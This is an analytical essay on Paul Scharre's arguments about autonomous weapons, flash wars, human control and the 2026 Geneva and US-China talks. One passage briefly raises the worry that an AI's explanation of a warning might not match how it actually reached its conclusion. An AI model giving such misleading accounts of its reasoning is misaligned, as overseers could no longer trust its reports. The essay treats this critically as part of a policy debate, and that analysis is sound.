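Stock trades take effect almost instantly, but weapons have to travel, and AI will not greatly change how fast missiles and aircraft fly. Scharre said in the 2018 talk that a flash war between physical weapons was "probably not that plausible", because people could at least begin to react. In the 2025 interview, he estimated that an exchange of missile salvos might take several hours and a ground invasion days or weeks.

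CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), an announcement of the interview, describes the world as "hurtling toward" a point where war outpaces human control. Scharre himself expected slower change, with isolated uses of autonomous weapons within five to ten years, wider use and small swarms within 15 to 20, and something like machine-speed war in perhaps 30 or 40. The first forecast already looks too cautious, given the two attacks reported in Ukraine in 2026. Scharre admitted that AI had repeatedly advanced faster than he expected. But he thinks the main obstacle is how slowly militaries change their organisation and methods, so faster progress in AI would not necessarily bring machine-speed war forward by as much.

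He makes an exception for cyberspace, where distance hardly matters and software already acts faster than people can. He said Russian cyberattacks had disabled some Ukrainian digital infrastructure within seconds, and that a cyber conflict could unfold in minutes. The comparison with the stock market fits much better here because programs on both sides can act on each other directly.

Scharre also conceded that "there aren't really historical examples of accidental wars". Leaders have miscalculated, but they have generally had time to decide whether an incident should lead to war. He does not expect a collision between drones to start a full-scale war unless leaders want an excuse for one. This history is reassuring only while leaders still have time to decide, and a true flash war would take that time away.

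A slower kind of escalation seems more likely in the near future. If a drone sinks a boat, the other side may not know whether the drone's owner ordered the attack, and public anger may make it hard for leaders to back down. People would still make the later decisions, so this would not be a flash war, but an autonomous weapon could have created the crisis. Scharre points out that a commander can tell people to defend themselves but not start a war, and trust them to work out what that means. He doubts that AI systems would understand such an instruction as reliably.

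### The RAND wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, explored some of these ideas in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The players managed a conflict involving AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. They used these settings to show resolve, much as a government might move troops closer to a border. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation the players had not intended.

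This suggests a danger that the stock market comparison leaves out. A government may give its weapons more autonomy as a threat to make the enemy back down, which would make an accident more likely during a crisis. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. They found that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

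The game is modest evidence because a single game can show how escalation might happen but not how often it would, and the result depends on assumptions about how future machines will behave. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended games with more scenarios. Burgess Laird, who co-wrote the study, complained in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that exaggerated forecasts had too much influence on discussion of military AI.

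Flash wars have nevertheless become a standard concern among defence analysts. *Algorithmic Stability*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, includes them in a survey of the dangers that researchers attribute to military AI. The survey also includes the risk that, even without autonomous weapons, planners might rely on recommendations from AI systems that they do not understand and that fail in unfamiliar situations.

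## Why does Scharre favour human control over a total ban?

If some failures are inevitable and enemies will try to cause more, governments could ban autonomous weapons altogether or keep a person in control of attacks wherever that is practical. Scharre recommends human control, both because of what people add to a weapon and because of what governments are likely to agree to.

### Three roles for a person

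Scharre divides the human operator's work into three roles. As an essential operator, the person does something the weapon needs to hit its target. As a moral agent, the person judges whether the attack is right, for example whether destroying the target is worth the likely harm to civilians. As a fail-safe, the person can stop or change an attack if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

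In an incident from the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, one crew filled all three roles. Two American F-15E jets went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia with a missile that an officer on board steered using video from its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

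Scharre thinks machines can take over the first role more easily than the other two. A GPS-guided bomb needs nobody to steer it, but a crew that could watch the target and abort the attack would still act as moral agent and fail-safe. Automation also does much of the flying on an airliner, and the pilots are there mainly in case it fails.

The moral role is hard to automate partly because obeying the law isn't always enough. CNAS (2018) recounts a story from *Army of None* in which Scharre's squad encountered a little girl who was helping enemy fighters. The law of war allowed the soldiers to shoot her because she was taking part in hostilities, but they were sure it would be wrong and moved away. A machine programmed to attack every lawful target would have killed her. Its designers could add a rule against shooting children, but they would have to think of such cases in advance.

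### Combining software and people

Scharre's model is C-RAM, an American system that protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its radars automatically find and track incoming fire, and a computer does the aiming. Because friendly aircraft often fly near the bases, the software also creates a zone around each aircraft where the system will not fire. A person then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the shot.

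C-RAM guards against mistaken shots with both software and a person who must approve each shot. Scharre thinks it has both because engineers designed it after the Patriot shootdowns. The software can track aircraft more precisely than a person, but the person may notice something the designers did not foresee. Scharre compares this approval to a stock market's circuit breaker.

Scharre bases his account of the operator's role on one operator's description and gives no figures for how often people have stopped a bad shot. He warns that a crew that trusts the machine too much would be in the loop "in name only".

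Sometimes there is no time for a person to approve each shot. At least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can be set to fire unless someone intervenes, because a large salvo could overwhelm human operators. Scharre accepts these supervised autonomous weapons, which defend bases and vehicles with people in them and attack objects rather than people.

Scharre's three settings for a remote weapon that loses contact also differ in how the weapon may defend itself:

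| Setting | What the weapon may attack | How it may defend itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Only targets that people have already approved | Jamming and other non-lethal measures |
| Fail-dangerous | Only targets that people have already approved | Limited, proportionate lethal force |
| Fail-deadly | Approved targets and any others it finds | Lethal force |

Scharre thinks the fail-dangerous setting may be justified, even though the weapon would be fully autonomous when defending itself. He is not convinced that militaries need fail-deadly weapons for offensive operations, but concedes that such weapons could sometimes pose less overall risk to friendly forces.

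### Do people still improve on machines?

Scharre argues for combining people and machines by analogy with chess. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, he founded "centaur chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. The computer catches blunders, while the person manages strategy and chooses between the suggestions of different programs. Scharre wrote in 2016 that these teams were better than people or computers alone.

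Scharre weakens this claim in a footnote to the same report. He concedes that people add nothing, and may even introduce errors, when they have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, and he compares this to defending against a missile salvo. He also expected this time threshold to rise as computers improved, until people added nothing however long they had. His source was a 2013 blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen, and the post's title already suggested that this turning point might be approaching.

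Chess has very probably passed that point. Programs have improved enormously since 2016, and a person who overrules the best of them is more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. Go has developed similarly. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, Scharre (2017) described how AlphaGo Zero learned the game without any human examples. After three days it beat the 2016 version of AlphaGo, which had learned from 30 million human moves, by 100 games to none.

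Scharre's case for a human fail-safe does not depend on the chess analogy. Chess has fixed rules, and nobody feeds the computer a false position. In war, a person who is worse than the machine at ordinary decisions could still be valuable on the rare occasion when the machine is badly wrong, as long as the person recognises the mistake in time.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Scharre's main example of such an occasion is the decision of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov knew that the system was new and might not work, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He checked with the early-warning radars, which had detected nothing. He later said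 he had thought the odds were 50-50, but he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight glinting off clouds.

Scharre argues that an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, replied that modern AI might do better, because large language models have a lot of information about the context and the stakes, and developers can train them to be cautious. They might therefore also have flagged a five-missile attack as suspicious.

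"They might, maybe," Scharre answered, but he asked how reliably. AI systems often perform badly in situations unlike their training data, and nobody has data on a surprise nuclear attack. Engineers could not test this system in real conditions, as they can test a self-driving car on real roads. Its explanation of a warning might also not match how it reached its conclusion. Scharre recalled VRYAN, a Soviet system meant to predict an American attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. KGB agents had an incentive to file reports, so they fed it bogus data.

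People lack data too, since no officer has experienced a surprise nuclear attack. Scharre's answer therefore depends on people being better than machines at handling unfamiliar situations and understanding what is at stake. Petrov's judgement alone is weak evidence for this, because another officer might have reported an attack. But people also recognised other false alarms in time. In 1980, for example, a faulty computer chip led American commanders to report 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles before they discovered the error.

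Scharre would rather use AI to help someone in Petrov's position. He suggests training it to argue that an alarm is false, so that people know what to check.

### What Scharre recommended in 2016

Scharre does not argue against a ban in the 2016 report. He concludes that the military necessity of autonomous weapons must be "quite high" to justify the risk, because failures are inevitable over a long enough period. He sees a clear need for supervised defences against missiles, but much less need for offensive weapons that nobody can supervise. He also cites Perrow's advice to weigh a system's potential for catastrophe against the cost of an alternative, which may mean doing without some systems.

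Scharre asks governments to be more open about their policies on autonomy in weapons and to develop common "rules of the road". He cites as precedents other weapons that states regulated or banned because they considered them destabilising. Someone could accept all of this and still support a ban. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for one, hosts the report on its website.

### The case against a total ban

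Scharre made his case against a total ban elsewhere, in his 2017 remarks to UN experts. He warned that giving up a technology could mean losing uses of automation that make war more humane, although he also opposed a "headlong rush" towards autonomy. Because the technology was changing so quickly, he suggested asking which decisions people should make even if every imaginable technology were available.

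In *Army of None*, Scharre emphasised politics, writing that the countries supporting a ban were "not major military powers" and that most of them wanted to tie the hands of stronger countries. A reviewer pointed out that China declared support for some kind of ban on 13 April 2018, after the book had gone to print, and that campaigners, not great powers, had arguably led the way to the treaty against anti-personnel landmines.

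Scharre explained this preference most fully in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), an article in Foreign Affairs. A total ban would require countries that already had supervised defences to give up protection they relied on. Governments were reluctant to renounce a potentially valuable weapon over harms that were uncertain and still in the future. The United States and Russia opposed a treaty, and he thought a ban would be meaningless without the major powers.

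Scharre's reasoning about military value is not entirely consistent. He writes in the article that the value of autonomous weapons is unknown, but concludes that it is "simply too great" for a ban to succeed. Both claims can hold only if a ban would fail because of what governments hope to gain from the weapons, whether or not they are right.

Negotiators would also have to agree on what to ban. Scharre observed that officials call for "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment" without a working definition of either, according to Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*.

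Compliance with a rule requiring human control would be hard to verify. Other countries can count missile silos, but whether a weapon needs human approval depends on software and procedures that militaries keep secret. Scharre made this point to 80,000 Hours about nuclear weapons, and it applies at least as strongly to drones, since a software upgrade could make many remotely controlled drones autonomous. But he does not think verification is always necessary. Many arms control agreements have no inspections, and the United States gave up biological weapons even though other countries might cheat, because it considered them too dangerous to use.

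### Narrower limits

Scharre suggests several narrower agreements that countries could pursue separately. One would set a minimum for human involvement, requiring a person to know enough about the target, weapon, surroundings and context to judge whether an attack was lawful before authorising it. Countries could also limit where, for how long and against what targets autonomous weapons may operate. Scharre acknowledges that such rules would legitimise the weapons that complied with them.

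He also suggests banning autonomous weapons that target people. Besides the problem of armed civilians, a machine would struggle to tell a real surrender from a fake one. He had already argued in 2016 that militaries hardly need such weapons. Attackers on foot move slowly enough for a person to approve each shot, and where jamming is likely, the most useful targets are radars, missile launchers and aircraft. The war in Ukraine weakens this last point, because both sides use small drones against soldiers and try to jam each other's links. This ban would cover the kind of weapons in the reported test near Chasiv Yar.

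Scharre wants every nuclear power to promise that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain adopted such policies in 2022, France has made a similar statement, and Presidents Biden and Xi later agreed on the principle.

Russia is the most worrying exception. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could detect a nuclear attack and, if the country's leaders did not respond, transfer launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a bunker. Russian officials said in 2018 that it was still operational.

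Scharre's other proposals are meant to prevent accidents. Countries could share methods for testing military AI and agree on how autonomous drones should behave near each other. His model is a 1972 US-Soviet agreement that reduced incidents between the two navies. He added in *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, published in Harvard International Review, that states could be more open about how they check whether new weapons are lawful.

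### Objections from both sides

Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the other members of Stop Killer Robots want a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons. Scharre's own findings support their case. If testing can't rule out a catastrophic failure, the most direct way to prevent one is not to use the weapon. And if people trust machines too readily, as the Patriot crews did, requiring a person to approve attacks may not help much. Such misplaced trust is also a problem for a treaty that would ban only weapons without human control, because negotiators would still have to define control that is more than nominal.

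*Banning Autonomous Weapons* challenges the claims that these weapons could follow rules better than people and that the weapons are inevitable even with a ban. Scharre's argument about the major powers is vulnerable here because it describes what governments want now, which campaigners are trying to change.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin objects to a ban for a different reason. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, he argues that soldiers commit war crimes frighteningly often, so an autonomous weapon needs only to behave better than the average soldier. Scharre agrees that automation can make attacks more precise, but average behaviour does not measure how bad the worst failure could be.

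Suppose a force makes 100 attacks a day for 100 days. If soldiers choose the wrong target 2% of the time, they make 200 wrong attacks, spread over the period. If autonomous weapons choose wrongly 1% of the time, they make 100, but a shared fault could concentrate all 100 on a single day. The machines would meet Arkin's standard and still cause the mass failure that Scharre fears.

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote earlier papers in the CNAS series with Scharre, and Lauren Kahn question whether the law should treat autonomy as all or nothing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), they argue that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is, meaning how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets. They also distinguish the use of a weapon from earlier decisions about whether to start an operation and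 which targets to pursue, in which AI may advise people without being a weapon itself.

This approach suits Scharre's concept of damage potential, which is also a matter of degree. But a treaty has to specify what it forbids, and a sliding scale would give governments that oppose limits more to dispute.

### Human control in 2026

Scharre wrote his March 2026 essay for CNAS in response to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted access to Anthropic's Claude model without guardrails, while the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about domestic mass surveillance and weapons that choose whom to kill. Scharre argued that the United States must adopt AI faster and keep it under human control. In his view, militaries need rules because they want their weapons to work as intended, not because autonomy is inherently illegal or unethical.

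He also wrote that, as people hand over more tasks, they "will not be able to effectively supervise everything AI is doing" and will have to trust it. That prediction is hard to reconcile with his 2016 advice to rely on a human fail-safe. If people can't supervise AI closely, safety will depend more on testing and on limits set in advance, such as where a weapon can go and what it can attack.

In a CNN interview that August, Scharre discussed the dangers of letting machines choose targets and how countries could prevent the worst scenarios, according to CNAS's *UN, Red Cross Call for Rules on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

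In November, governments met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which they have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order.

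The United States and Russia resisted, and other countries kept weakening the text to win them over, as Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Early on 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing.

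The outcome supports Scharre's prediction that major powers would block a total ban. But the rejected wording allowed for restrictions as well as prohibitions, so the narrower rules he favours may be no easier to agree on in Geneva. Scharre partly anticipated this problem by suggesting that countries also use other forums, including talks between the United States and China.

The US and China did discuss human control that week. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither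 side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Bessent described the commitment in two ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which seems to include a drone's choice of target. But he also said no "major military operation" should start unless a human is involved. A commander could meet that standard by ordering an attack and then letting thousands of drones choose their own targets.
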